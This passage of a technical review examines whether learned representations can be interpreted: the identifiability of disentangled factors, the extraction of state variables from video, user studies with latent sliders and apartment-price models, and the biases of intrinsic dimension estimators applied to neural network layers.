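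The images were simple and the methods date from 2018 or earlier, so the exact percentages may not apply to current models. Some runs scored well, which suggests that training can favour unmixed factors. But identifying those runs requires labels, and user tests are needed to find out whether people understand the high-scoring models better.

Runs can also differ for reasons other than mixing. Wang, Tsin and Engel (2023), in *Predictive variational autoencoder for learning robust representations of time-series data*, trained 288 variational autoencoders on artificial data with three clusters. None of them separated the clusters well. Models with similar, low error on new data tended to have less similar latent spaces. The comparison allowed for any rotation, reflection, shift or rescaling, so a 45° rotation would not have counted as a difference. Wang and colleagues attribute this pattern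 partly to models that separate points by their noise.

### What can single out the right coordinates

Labels are the most direct remedy. If someone records the slant of some of the drawings, training can tie one coordinate to slant. This approach requires knowing in advance which factors matter and having names for them.

A less demanding approach uses an auxiliary variable, such as the identity of the person who made each drawing. Suppose that a second person's slants vary twice as much, with a standard deviation of 2, while thickness varies as before, so the cloud of their drawings is an ellipse. Slant and thickness are still independent, but the rotated coordinates z₁ and z₂ now have a correlation of 0.6, which reveals that each coordinate mixes slant and thickness. Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch a proof for data that come in known segments with different distributions. The proof requires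 more segments than dimensions, and each additional segment adds conditions that a wrong solution has to meet.

Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016) used segments of a time series in this way in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*. They describe their result as the first rigorous and general identifiability proof for nonlinear ICA. The method recovers each factor only up to a transformation of that factor alone. In the simplest models, it can recover the square of a factor instead of the factor itself, so a stroke that leans left would get the same value as one that leans equally far right.

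The order of the data can help even when the distribution never changes. Suppose the drawings are ordered so that slant changes slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 between one drawing and the next, and thickness changes quickly, with a correlation of 0.1. True slant is unrelated to the previous drawing's thickness, but z₁ has a correlation of 0.4 with the previous z₂, so a method that checks for independence across time can reject the rotation.

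The factors can be identified here because they change at different rates. If slant and thickness were Gaussian and equally slow, z₁ and z₂ would be just as slow, and independent at every delay. Smoothness over time alone therefore cannot identify the factors. Hyvärinen and colleagues review a proof that requires each factor to have its own pattern of correlation over time, and a later proof that drops this condition but requires the factors to be sufficiently non-Gaussian.

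Sparsity could also distinguish the original coordinates from rotated ones. If slant changed one set of pixels and thickness another, each rotated coordinate would change both sets. A method that limits how many observed variables (here, pixels) each factor can influence would therefore reject the rotated coordinates.

Buchholz and colleagues instead restrict the mixing function. Their strongest results are for conformal maps, which preserve angles and so only rotate, reflect and rescale a small enough patch. If there are three or more factors and at most one is Gaussian, these maps are identifiable up to the order and signs of the factors, a shift and a common scale. A similar result holds for two factors under extra conditions. Maps that preserve volume are not identifiable, because the factor space can be swirled in endless ways without changing volumes.

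An intermediate case is a map in which small changes to different factors move the data at right angles to each other. Buchholz and colleagues proved that no gradual deformation can turn such a map into a wrong solution while preserving these right angles, the distribution of the data and the behaviour near the boundary. This rules out the swirl, but there could still be a separate wrong solution that no gradual change can reach.

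*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) goes further, concluding that independent factors with perpendicular effects are identifiable without labels. This is compatible with the results of Hyvärinen and Pajunen and of Locatello and colleagues, because those results allow any invertible mixing and the new one does not. The paper nevertheless presents its result as a direct challenge to theirs. Perpendicular effects do not make the factors identifiable in the round Gaussian cloud, because a 45° rotation preserves all right angles, and Buchholz and colleagues note that any theorem of this kind needs to exclude such cases. The 2026 paper also suggests, more practically, that variational autoencoders often disentangle factors in artificial images because their training favours perpendicular effects.

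All these theorems are about recovering the factors that the model assumes, and most require those factors to be independent. In the parcel example, heavy parcels were always in a dim room, so weight and dimness were not independent in the training photographs. A method that required independent coordinates could not have returned weight and dimness, the coordinates a person would want.

### When fewer dimensions cost continuity

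Low dimension and smoothness can also conflict. The circle in the first section was an example: a single number that tells all its points apart has to jump somewhere. To see why, let h(θ) be any continuous number assigned to the angle θ, and consider

d(θ) = h(θ) − h(θ + 180°).

At 180°, the two values being subtracted have swapped places, so d(180°) = −d(0°). Since d is continuous, it must be zero at some angle from 0° to 180°, so h has the same value at two opposite points on the circle.

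The angle gives each point on the circle a different number, but it jumps at 0°, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. The points at 0.1° and 359.9° are ten times closer together than those at 1° and 359°, but their angles differ by more (359.8 compared with 358).

An ordinary encoder is continuous, so if it represents a circle with one number, it has to give some different points the same value. For example, it could assign each angle its own value up to 350° and then fall steeply back to 0 over the last 10°. The angle 355° would then get the value 175, the same as the opposite point of the circle, and the decoder could not reproduce both. Two numbers, cos θ and sin θ, distinguish every point, but they use one more dimension than the circle has.

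The same argument shows that a continuous map from a plane to a line can't keep all points distinct. On every circle in the plane, it gives two opposite points the same number. A discontinuous map can keep all points distinct by interleaving decimal digits. For example, (0.12, 0.34) becomes 0.1324, from which we can recover both numbers. But (0.4999, 0.5) becomes 0.4590909, while (0.5, 0.5) becomes 0.55, so changing the input by 0.0001 changes the result by about 0.09. This one-dimensional representation loses no information, but it is much harder to read than the two original numbers.

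This conflict arises in real systems, such as a pendulum that can swing over the top. Its state consists of an angle and an angular velocity, so the possible states form a tube. If we flatten the tube into a ring on a page, we can describe each state with two continuous numbers, its horizontal and vertical positions. Direction from the centre then represents the angle, and distance from the centre grows with velocity, but neither position is itself the angle or the velocity. A network restricted to two continuous coordinates cannot use the angle as one of them.

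### State variables from video

Physicists call the numbers that fully describe a system at one moment its state variables. In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) tried to find them in videos of nine systems, from a pendulum to a fire. A single frame holds 49,152 numbers but doesn't show how fast anything is moving, so they trained a network to predict each pair of frames from the pair before it.

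Shrinking this network's middle layer to the smallest possible size made the predictions fail. Chen and colleagues therefore left the layer large and estimated the intrinsic dimension of its activations from how quickly the number of neighbouring points grows with distance. In two dimensions, doubling the distance gives four times as many neighbours, and in four dimensions sixteen times as many. They then trained a second autoencoder to compress the activations to as many coordinates as the estimated dimension.

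A double pendulum, one arm hanging from the end of another, has four state variables: the angle and angular velocity of each arm. Columbia Engineering (2022) reported that the method's estimate was 4.7. Chen and colleagues rounded this to the nearest even number, 4, because positions and velocities come in pairs. Rounding to the nearest whole number would have given 5, so the method needed a little physics to get the right answer. For the fire, it returned 24 variables, and nobody knows the true number.

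Two of the four variables for the double pendulum corresponded loosely to the angles of the arms. The team compared the other two with velocities, energies and combinations of known quantities, but Chen said that "nothing seemed to match perfectly". Each time they restarted the program, it found the same number of variables, but the variables were different. This is consistent with non-identifiability, although variation between training runs could also contribute.

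Chen and colleagues could still partly predict the familiar quantities from all four variables together by training a small nonlinear network, in effect a powerful probe. The table compares this network's errors with those of the same kind of network given the first four principal components of a 64-dimensional latent space.

| Quantity in the double pendulum | Error from the four learned variables | Error from four principal components |
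|---|---|---|
| Angle of first arm | 10.3° | 16.9° |
| Angle of second arm | 10.2° | 16.9° |
| Angular velocity of first arm | 88° per second | 197° per second |
| Angular velocity of second arm | 127° per second | 322° per second |

Compression also made long-range predictions more stable, a benefit unrelated to whether the variables could be named. When the network fed its own predictions back in as inputs, versions with 64 or 8,192 latent dimensions soon produced blurred or empty images of the double pendulum. Passing the predictions through the four variables kept the images plausible for longer, though each step was less accurate.

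These variables often jumped from one moment to the next, which made them useless for calculus. Huang, Cho and Chen (2024), in *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos*, added a penalty on large jumps. A network can satisfy such a penalty by shrinking everything into a tiny region, so they also rewarded it for spreading the variables out. They then trained another network F to describe how the variables V change:

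dV/dt = F(V).

Solving F(V) = 0 gives the states in which nothing moves. For the pendulums, decoding the stable solution produced an image of the arms hanging straight down, a state that need not appear in the training videos. Near such a state, F is approximately linear, and the eigenvalues of its matrix of partial derivatives give the frequency of small oscillations. Averaged over three runs, the estimated frequency for the single pendulum was 5.16, compared with a true value of 5.43. For a mass on a spring, the estimate was 10.6, compared with a true value of 8.9, an error of 19%.

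Neither calculation requires naming the coordinates. A smooth, invertible change of coordinates moves the resting state to a new position, but the resting state still decodes to the same image. The change also replaces J with MJM⁻¹, where M is the matrix of the change's partial derivatives. MJM⁻¹ has the same eigenvalues as J, so even rotating the variables by 45° or swirling them would leave the frequency unchanged.

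Smoothness mattered for these calculations because they depend on derivatives. Without the added constraints, the same procedure located the resting states of the three mechanical systems less accurately and missed some of the double pendulum's chaotic motions. Huang and colleagues treat such findings as starting points for further analysis, since F only approximates the true dynamics and may be wrong where the videos provide little data.

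## Do people understand compact representations better when tested?

Chen and colleagues extracted four variables from videos of a double pendulum. Four is well within Miller's limit, but nobody could name them all. An experiment has to vary the number of coordinates and their organisation separately to show which matters more to people's understanding. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) did this with a matching task in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*.

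### Matching a target with sliders

A generative model, such as the decoder of an autoencoder, turns a short latent vector into an image or a curve. In the task, the participant sees a starting item and a target, which the model has produced from two different latent vectors. Each latent coordinate has a slider that changes the starting item immediately, and the participant tries to match the target to within a set tolerance. After 30 or 45 seconds, the participant may skip to the next item. An exact match is always possible because the same model produced both items.

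People can set the size in one movement if they know that the second slider controls it. If they don't know what the sliders do, they can still succeed by nudging each in turn and watching the percentage of agreement, but this is slower and often fails. The task therefore tests whether people can name or use the coordinates, which is the first of the three senses of interpretability.

Ross and colleagues began with two artificial datasets whose true factors are known. The images in dSprites show a white shape that varies in form, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. Each item in Sinelines is a series of 64 values that adds a wave to a straight line,

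xₜ = z₁t + z₂ + z₃ · sin(z₄t + z₅),

so its five factors are the line's slope and height and the wave's amplitude, frequency and phase.

For each dataset, the first study compared a plain autoencoder, a variational autoencoder and a model whose sliders were the true factors, all with five coordinates. Ninety crowd workers took part, 15 for each combination of dataset and test (the sliders, or one of two versions of a simpler test), and each worked with all three models in random order. In a second study, 105 other workers matched handwritten digits, 15 for each of seven models. Thirteen students also did versions of the tasks while thinking aloud.

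### Same number of dimensions, different results

The table gives the averages for the slider task on the artificial data. The disentanglement score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely each coordinate tracks a single true factor. Participants rated difficulty from 1 to 7.

| Dataset | Model with five coordinates | Disentanglement score | Share of items completed | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
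| dSprites | Plain autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.15 | 6.9 |
| dSprites | Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.51 | 6.2 |
| dSprites | True factors | 1.00 | 0.75 | 4.2 |
| Sinelines | Plain autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.34 | 5.9 |
| Sinelines | Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.63 | 4.1 |
| Sinelines | True factors | 1.00 | 0.83 | 4.0 |

On dSprites, people completed fewer than one in five items with the plain autoencoder and three in four with the true factors. The number of dimensions was the same throughout, so it can't explain the difference.

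The students' comments suggest that sliders were easier to understand when each one controlled a single factor. One student identified all five true factors in dSprites while solving the first item. With the variational autoencoder, the same student noticed that two sliders moved the shape diagonally, found this confusing, and resorted to trial and error. The diagonal movement resembles the 45° rotation of slant and thickness in the previous section, except that it mixed horizontal and vertical position and the mixture was also nonlinear. With the plain autoencoder, the student couldn't work out what the sliders did.

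Each set of averages came from only 15 people. Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests, so they counted a result as significant only if its p-value was below 0.00011. The difference in completion between the plain autoencoder and the true factors met this standard on both datasets, but the variational autoencoder's differences from the other two did not. On dSprites, the variational autoencoder also did no better than the plain autoencoder on cumulative error, which adds up the mismatch over the whole time someone spends on an item.

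People did best on Sinelines with the true-factor model, which can reproduce every item in the dataset exactly. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that some models are easier to use because they can draw only a narrow range of items, so people are more likely to find the target by chance. Smoothness is harder to rule out, because a variational autoencoder adds noise to its latent vectors during training, which encourages neighbouring vectors to decode to similar items, and the study did not measure how abruptly each decoder's output changed as its sliders moved.

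### A test that missed the difference

The simpler test resembles how papers usually present latent coordinates. Participants saw one item and guessed whether a particular coordinate was low, medium or high. To help them, the screen showed either a row of items in which only that coordinate changed or groups of examples with low, medium and high values.

None of the differences between models were statistically significant, and some were in the opposite direction to the one expected. On Sinelines, people who saw grouped examples answered 81% of the questions correctly for the plain autoencoder and 65% for the true factors. When asked whether they agreed that the coordinate made sense, they gave both models an average rating of 3.73 out of 5.

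Part of the trouble was that phase is circular. Its lowest and highest values give almost the same wave, so people could not tell "low" from "high", even though phase is a true factor with a simple meaning. The plain autoencoder had an advantage because its examples of high and low values sometimes varied so little that participants could match the pictures without thinking about what the coordinate did. The students who thought aloud described doing this.

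This is a reason to be cautious about figures that show a row of images changing from left to right. Readers may find such a row equally convincing whether the coordinate is entangled or tracks a real factor.

### From five dimensions to ten

The study of handwritten digits varied both the number of dimensions and their organisation. The best model was semi-supervised. Ross and colleagues gave it the identity of each digit during training, and participants could choose the digit with a separate set of buttons, which left the sliders to control only style. With five sliders, participants completed 73% of the items with this model, 62% with a variational autoencoder trained to keep its coordinates statistically independent, 40% with an ordinary variational autoencoder and 38% with a plain autoencoder.

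They also tested the plain and semi-supervised models with ten sliders:

| Measure | Plain autoencoder, 5 → 10 | Semi-supervised model, 5 → 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean share of items completed | 0.38 → 0.35 | 0.73 → 0.71 |
| Median number completed, out of 7 | 3 → 1 | 5 → 6 |
| Cumulative error, in thousands | 15.7 → 47.8 | 6.3 → 7.6 |
| Difficulty, from 1 to 7 | 5.6 → 5.3 | 3.4 → 4.4 |
| Model's error in copying new digits | 15.5 → 7.2 | 20.8 → 20.7 |

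Doubling the number of dimensions hardly changed mean completion, while the choice of model changed it a great deal. There are several reasons to be cautious about the result for dimensions.

The samples are too small to rule out a substantial effect. With 15 people in each group and scores that varied this much, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.2 for either model. Only the tripling of the plain autoencoder's cumulative error came near significance (p = 0.002).

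Ross and colleagues also left out of their averages anyone who solved none of the seven items. For the plain autoencoder with ten sliders, they kept 42% of participants, the lowest share for any model, so they needed about 36 people to get 15. If we count the excluded participants as having completed nothing, its average falls from 0.35 to about 0.15. For the semi-supervised model with ten sliders, they kept 88%, and the same correction gives about 0.63. The share for the plain autoencoder with five sliders lies between these two, so its corrected average is between 0.16 and 0.33. The extra dimensions could therefore eliminate anywhere from almost none to about half of the successes.

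The larger semi-supervised model had ten sliders, but only about six were active. The students described the other four as doing little or nothing, with labels such as "ignore". The training penalty had switched these coordinates off, which fits the last row of the table, where the extra coordinates halved the plain autoencoder's copying error but left the semi-supervised model's almost unchanged. The results for this model are therefore weak evidence of how people would cope with ten meaningful sliders. The larger plain autoencoder could draw a wider variety of digits, which may have made its targets harder to find, apart from any effect of having more sliders.

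Students' reported understanding changed more than their task completion did. Students rated how strongly they agreed that they understood what many of the dimensions meant. The semi-supervised model averaged 3.6 out of 5 with five sliders and 2.4 with ten, while the plain autoencoder with five sliders averaged 1.4. Only five students used each size, and sliders that do nothing would lower this rating even if the others were clear.

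The students' labels are more informative than their ratings. For one slider of the smaller semi-supervised model, all five students independently wrote something about rotation or skew, while few of them could label any slider of the plain autoencoder. When they understood the sliders, they knew which one to move and in which direction. Otherwise they watched the percentage, which one student said took so little thought that they could hold a conversation at the same time.

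Nearly all of the students found the semi-supervised model the easiest to understand, largely because they could choose the digit, which the labels made possible. The experiment is therefore good evidence that organisation helps people understand a model, but weaker evidence that a method can find that organisation without labels.

### Sliders for larger models

Modern image generators have far more than ten latent dimensions. StyleGAN2, which generates realistic photographs, can have 512 or more, and interface designers usually reduce them with PCA before giving people sliders.

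*GANSlider* (Dang, Mecke and Buschek, 2022) varied the number of sliders in a similar matching task. The number of possible settings grows exponentially with the number of sliders, but with ordinary sliders, each additional one required a roughly constant number of extra actions, because people mostly adjusted them one at a time. This suggests that, within the range tested, difficulty rises steadily with dimension, with no sharp limit at seven or any other number. However, the study measured effort, and someone can adjust a slider successfully without knowing what it means.

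*LatentGandr* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested a more careful way of choosing the dimensions. If the data lie on a curved surface, the directions PCA finds across the whole latent space may fit no part of it well. LatentGandr instead runs PCA within small neighbourhoods of the space, so the directions follow the surface. On pictures of wild animals, six local directions captured the data more closely than eight global ones.

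Fifteen university students then recreated six target images with each version. Both versions had eight dimensions. Their images were about equally close to the targets with both versions, but the local version took more actions and more time. Participants found it slightly unclear in both versions which visual features each control affected, and several complained that some controls changed more than one feature at once. They tended to prefer the local version for finding a starting point and the global one for fine adjustments.

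Li and colleagues' accuracy results don't support their conclusion that local directions give more intuitive and accurate control. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the directions, because the local version replaced sliders with grids of images and asked people to choose a neighbourhood first. The study does show that a closer geometric fit, with the same small number of dimensions, was not enough to make the controls clear. People may also disagree about what a dimension means. When crowd workers classified 1,059 dimensions in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), their classifications were least consistent for dimensions that combined meaning with visual appearance.

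### Two inputs or eight

The largest experiments on how much people can take in concern a model's inputs instead of its learned coordinates. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, recruited 3,800 people for four experiments on predicting the prices of New York apartments. One model used only two inputs:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

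One model used two facts about each apartment, and the other added six more, including the number of bedrooms and the distance to the subway. Some people saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions, but everyone saw all eight facts. The researchers chose typical apartments for which the two models gave the same prediction after rounding, so only the presentation differed.

Before seeing each prediction, participants guessed what it would be. The 2021 version of the paper gives their average errors in the first experiment, with about 250 people in each group:

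| | Two inputs | Eight inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Formula visible | $132,000 | $261,000 |
| Formula hidden | $206,000 | $239,000 |

Fewer inputs made the model much easier to predict, especially when people could see the formula. With eight inputs, people who saw the formula did worse than those who did not. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same pattern. This strongly supports the idea that people can follow a computation only if it is short, although mental arithmetic with eight terms would be hard even for someone who could remember them all. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* likewise found that the size of a set of rules affects how well people can predict its results.

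Being able to predict the model did not help people use it. On typical apartments, people who saw the two-input formula followed the model's predictions no more closely than people given an eight-input model whose workings were hidden. Both groups would have been more accurate, on average, if they had accepted the predictions.

Seeing a model's formula did not help people catch its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, so it values the apartment at about $1.5 million, which is far too much. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who could not. There was no such difference in the third, perhaps because people had made their own estimates before they saw the model. The researchers suspected that the numbers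 on the screen had distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms removed the difference.

The number of inputs seemed to matter less for people's ability to catch mistakes. The researchers saw no strong effect, so they dropped the eight-input model from the fourth experiment. Their tables do contain a statistically significant effect for the three-bathroom apartment in the third experiment, but it accounts for only about 1% of the variation in people's answers.

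These results apply to learned representations only indirectly, because every input already had a name. A short rule can be usable without names, as "flag when a − b is more than 10" was in the parcel example, so a model with two unnamed coordinates might also be easy to predict, but its mistakes would be harder to catch. People could see that the three-bathroom apartment was strange because they knew what a bathroom was. A warning that a and b had an unusual combination of values would have told them much less.

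## Can the dimension of a representation be measured reliably?

The researchers chose the number of dimensions in the experiments with sliders and apartment prices, but for a layer in a trained network, researchers have to estimate the intrinsic dimension from a sample of activations. A claim that one layer is more compact than another therefore depends on how accurate those estimates are.

Strictly speaking, intrinsic dimension belongs to the region that the data points come from, not to the sample itself. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues, 2025) points out that a curve with enough bends can pass through every point of any finite dataset, which would make the dimension 1. Every estimator therefore needs assumptions about the shape of the region and how the points lie in it.

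### Distances to the nearest neighbours

Most dimension estimates for neural networks use the fact that the volume of a ball in d dimensions grows as the dth power of its radius. The simplest method is TwoNN, which Facco, d’Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. It needs only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour, r₁, and its second nearest, r₂.

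Suppose that the points near some chosen point have roughly even density, and draw a ball around it that just reaches the second neighbour. The first neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside. The chance that it lies in a smaller ball of radius r₂/x is the smaller ball's share of the volume, so

P(r₂/r₁ > x) = x⁻ᵈ.

The density has dropped out, so it can differ from one part of the data to another. The formula also implies that the natural logarithm of r₂/r₁ has an average of 1/d. To estimate d, we can therefore take the logarithm of the ratio for every point, average, and invert:

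d ≈ 1 / mean of log(r₂/r₁).

A mean logarithm of 0.10 gives an estimated dimension of 10, and the second neighbour is then typically about 10% farther away than the first. A mean of 0.05 gives an estimate of 20, with a difference of about 5%. High estimates therefore depend on small differences in distance.

Facco and colleagues sorted the ratios, discarded the largest 10%, and fitted a line to the rest instead of averaging. With 2,500 points, they got 13.9 for a 14-dimensional cube whose opposite faces were joined to remove its edges, and 2.01 for a rolled-up sheet. For a 20-dimensional cloud with some points very far out, they got 6.1 with all the ratios and 22.2 without the largest 10%.

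The maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE), which Levina and Bickel published in 2004, uses the first k neighbours of each point x. If Tᵢ is the distance to the ith neighbour, the estimate at x is

d(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) · Σᵢ log(Tₖ/Tᵢ) ]⁻¹,

where i runs from 1 to k − 1. TwoNN is the case k = 2. More neighbours reduce the random error, but the density then has to be even over a larger region.

### Changing the size of the neighbourhood

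A third estimator, GRIDE, lets the user set the size of the neighbourhood. *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2022) compares the distance to a point's kth neighbour with the distance to its (k/2)th neighbour. A ball that holds twice as many points has about twice the volume, so for large k the ratio of the two distances is close to 2^(1/d), where d is the dimension. This is 2 in one dimension and 1.07 in ten. GRIDE finds the d that makes the observed ratios most likely.

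Denti and colleagues tested it on 5,000 points along a spiral in three-dimensional space, with random noise added to each coordinate. One number is enough to locate a point on the spiral, so its dimension is 1.

| Neighbours compared | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd (TwoNN) | 2.99 |
| 2nd and 4th | 3.01 |
| 100th and 200th | 2.70 |
| 250th and 500th | 1.56 |
| 750th and 1,500th | 1.00 |

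At short distances, the noise spreads the points in all three dimensions, and the spiral is visible only at longer distances. An older way to measure at those distances is to run TwoNN on a random subset of the points, where neighbours are farther apart. On five points, a thousandth of the spiral, this gave an estimated dimension of 1.7, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 4.4.

We know the correct dimension here is 1 because Denti and colleagues built the spiral. For real activations, researchers usually try several values of k and look for a range over which the estimate stays stable. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) explains that if k is too small, the estimate mostly reflects local noise, and if k is too large, the curvature of the manifold distorts it. In that paper, halving or doubling k hardly changed which layer had the highest estimate,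 so the location of a peak may be more reliable than the estimated dimension there.

### Errors in both directions

These methods can fail even on simple shapes. *IdEst* (2026) applies them to points evenly spaced along a helix, which has dimension 1. Each point except the two at the ends is equally far from its neighbours on either side, so the ratio r₂/r₁ is 1 and its logarithm is 0. As the number of points grows, the TwoNN estimate goes to infinity. MLE also gives the wrong value. An estimator based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of lines that connects all the points, converges to 1. It relies on how the length of the network grows as points are added, so it does not need random spacing.

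Noise can be just as damaging. *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) tests TwoNN on slightly noisy spheres, with 500 points each in a 32-dimensional space to match the planned measurements on a network. The estimates were too high by factors of about 2 to 18, and a one-dimensional shape came out as 18.7. The average error exceeded the preset 50% limit, so the paper draws no conclusions from its estimates for the network.

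In high dimensions, estimates are usually too low instead. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, drew 5,000 points at random from balls of known dimension. Both TwoNN and MLE underestimated the dimension, and the gap grew drastically as the true dimension increased. One cause is that most points lie near the edge of the ball, where they have hardly any neighbours on one side. In 50 dimensions, 92% of the volume lies in the outermost 5% of the radius.

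Estimates of dimension can be too high, so it is unsafe to treat them as lower bounds, as researchers often do. Noise can inflate them, and Binnie and colleagues found that overestimates were common for points sampled from sets of rotations, which are curved and have no edges.

### Why the true dimension cannot rise

Schulte and Rügamer show that the bias also differs between layers, which makes comparisons between layers unreliable too. They start by observing that nearly all the standard components of a network have a finite Lipschitz constant. The main exception is self-attention, which combines information from different words in a language model, but it too has a finite constant if its inputs stay within a bounded region.

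One definition of dimension uses how quickly the share of the data near a point falls as the distance from it shrinks. The dimension at a point x is d if the share within a distance r of x falls in proportion to rᵈ as r goes to zero. Suppose a layer with Lipschitz constant L sends x to y. Every input within r/L of x lands within r of y, so the share of outputs within r of y is at least the share of inputs within r/L of x, which is proportional to (r/L)ᵈ, or L⁻ᵈ · rᵈ. Because L⁻ᵈ does not change as r shrinks, the output share falls no faster than rᵈ, and the dimension at y may be lower than d but not higher.

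Schulte and Rügamer show that the estimated dimension rises through the early layers of AlexNet, VGG and ResNet, even when all the images belong to a single category. It also rises through the early layers of three language models with between 6.9 and 8 billion parameters. The true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next, so estimates that were always too low by the same proportion could not rise either. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates do not track the true dimension, even in relative terms.

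For language models, the true dimension is zero in every layer. A vocabulary is finite, so one could list all possible texts of finite length one after another, and each text has one representation per layer at its last word. If a text has positive probability c, a ball of any radius r around its representation contains at least a share c of the data. The share therefore doesn't fall towards zero as a power of r, so d = 0. Schulte and Rügamer do not extend this argument to images, because they regard the finite number of values a stored pixel can take as a technical approximation to light that varies continuously.

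Both results are about distances that shrink to zero, which no sample of 10,000 texts can reach. At longer distances, the geometry of the representation may still change between layers. For example, if 20 points are scattered over the strip from the first section, which is a metre long and a centimetre wide, neighbours are typically a few centimetres apart, so TwoNN would give about 1. A layer that stretches the width a hundredfold turns the strip into a square and raises the expected estimate to about 2, even though the true dimension was already 2 and the layer's Lipschitz constant is only 100. The theorem therefore rules out early layers adding independent quantities, but a layer can make existing ones more prominent.

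### Spread across linear directions

Schulte and Rügamer then looked for the cause of the rise. In the language models, the distances from a representation to its near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts through the early layers, which brings their ratios closer to 1. For example, if r₁ and r₂ are 1.0 and 1.2, adding 1 to both changes the ratio from 1.2 to 1.1. If this happened at every point, the TwoNN estimate would rise from 5.5 to 10.5.

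The ambient dimension cannot be the cause, since it is 4,096 in every layer. The average angle between representations also changed little. The vectors did get longer, and Schulte and Rügamer consider this expansion a likely cause. But multiplying all distances by the same number does not change their ratios, so the expansion must have been uneven to be the cause.

They therefore measured how evenly the variance spreads over linear directions. If pᵢ is the share of the variance along the ith principal component, the von Neumann entropy is

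S = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ.

The entropy is 0 if one direction holds all the variance and log m if m directions hold equal shares. In both language models and image networks, the entropy rose and fell across layers in a pattern very similar to that of the estimated dimension. A layer can raise the entropy, but not the intrinsic dimension, by stretching some directions more than others, so the observed rise in entropy is not a contradiction.

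The similarity between the curves does not prove that the two quantities are the same, but it suggests a plausible interpretation of some published results. For example, Cheng and colleagues found a high-dimensional phase in the middle layers of language models, where the variance may simply be spread over more directions.

### Nouns and prepositions

The choice of texts can also determine the result. For *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) took four-sentence passages from Wikipedia, cut each one off at a chosen word in the last sentence, and collected that word's representation from the language model Qwen3-8B. With 10,000 passages per class and k = 128, GRIDE gave nouns a much higher dimension than prepositions in nearly every layer. But the sample had more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions.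 When they used 25 words from each class, matched for frequency, with 400 passages per word, the prepositions had the higher dimension.

A counting argument explains how this can happen. Suppose that N passages are divided evenly among n words, so that each word has m = N/n passages. Representations of the same word in different contexts tend to cluster together, so the m − 1 nearest neighbours of each point are other occurrences of the same word. GRIDE compares neighbours k/2 and k. If k is less than m, both are occurrences of the same word, and the estimate describes how that word's representation varies with context. If k/2 is at least m, both are other words, and the estimate describes how different words are arranged. The change begins when k = m, which means at

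n = N/k

different words. With 10,000 passages and k = 128, that is about 78 words, and the change is complete at twice as many, about 156.

In the first comparison, the 43 prepositions averaged 233 passages each and the nouns fewer than four. The estimate for prepositions therefore mostly reflected how a word's representation varies across contexts, while the estimate for nouns reflected how representations differ between words. The matched comparison measured variation across contexts for both classes. It suggests that a preposition's representation varies in more ways from context to context than a noun's does, but it doesn't show which class is more varied as a whole. To test that, one could compare 43 words from each class using neighbourhoods that extend past a single word, which by the same arithmetic would need a k of at least 466.

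Osman and colleagues tested the formula on 11 sets of passages that ranged from one noun to 10,000, with six values of k from 16 to 512. When plotted against k/m, the estimates for all six values fell on nearly the same curve, which rose where the formula predicts. The rise came at the predicted point in all eight models they tried, which had up to 12 billion parameters, and also when they used MLE instead of GRIDE.

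The clustering assumption held almost perfectly in early and middle layers. In the last layers, for the most varied sets, only 20% to 40% of the neighbours that should have been the same word actually were. Near the transition, this weaker clustering produced a second, sharper peak in the late layers, which Osman and colleagues consider an artefact. The broader peak in the middle layers appeared on both sides of the transition, so the choice of vocabulary probably does not explain it.

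### Counting linear directions instead

Since nearest-neighbour estimates seem to follow the spread of variance, one option is to measure that spread directly. Besides entropy, a common measure is the participation ratio,

PR = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance along the ith principal component. Like the exponential of the entropy, it equals m when m directions have equal variance and hardly changes when a faint direction is added. The table applies these measures to three examples from the first section.

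| Data | Components for 95% of variance | Participation ratio | Exponential of entropy | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat circle | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Circle bent through 100 coordinates | 95 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Strip, 1 m by 1 cm | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 |

As the bent circle shows, linear measures can complement an estimate of intrinsic dimension but not replace it.

They have sampling errors of their own. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that for P inputs and Q measured activations, the usual estimate of the participation ratio is roughly

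1 / (1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ),

where γ is the true value. If γ is 50 and the layer has 4,096 activations, 100 inputs give about 33 and 1,000 inputs give about 47. Two datasets of different sizes could therefore seem to differ in dimension when they do not. Chun and colleagues remove most of this bias by leaving out the terms in which the same input or the same activation appears twice. When they used only a tenth of their 483 sentences per language on a Llama 3 model, the uncorrected estimate was far too low, though it preserved the general rise and fall across layers.

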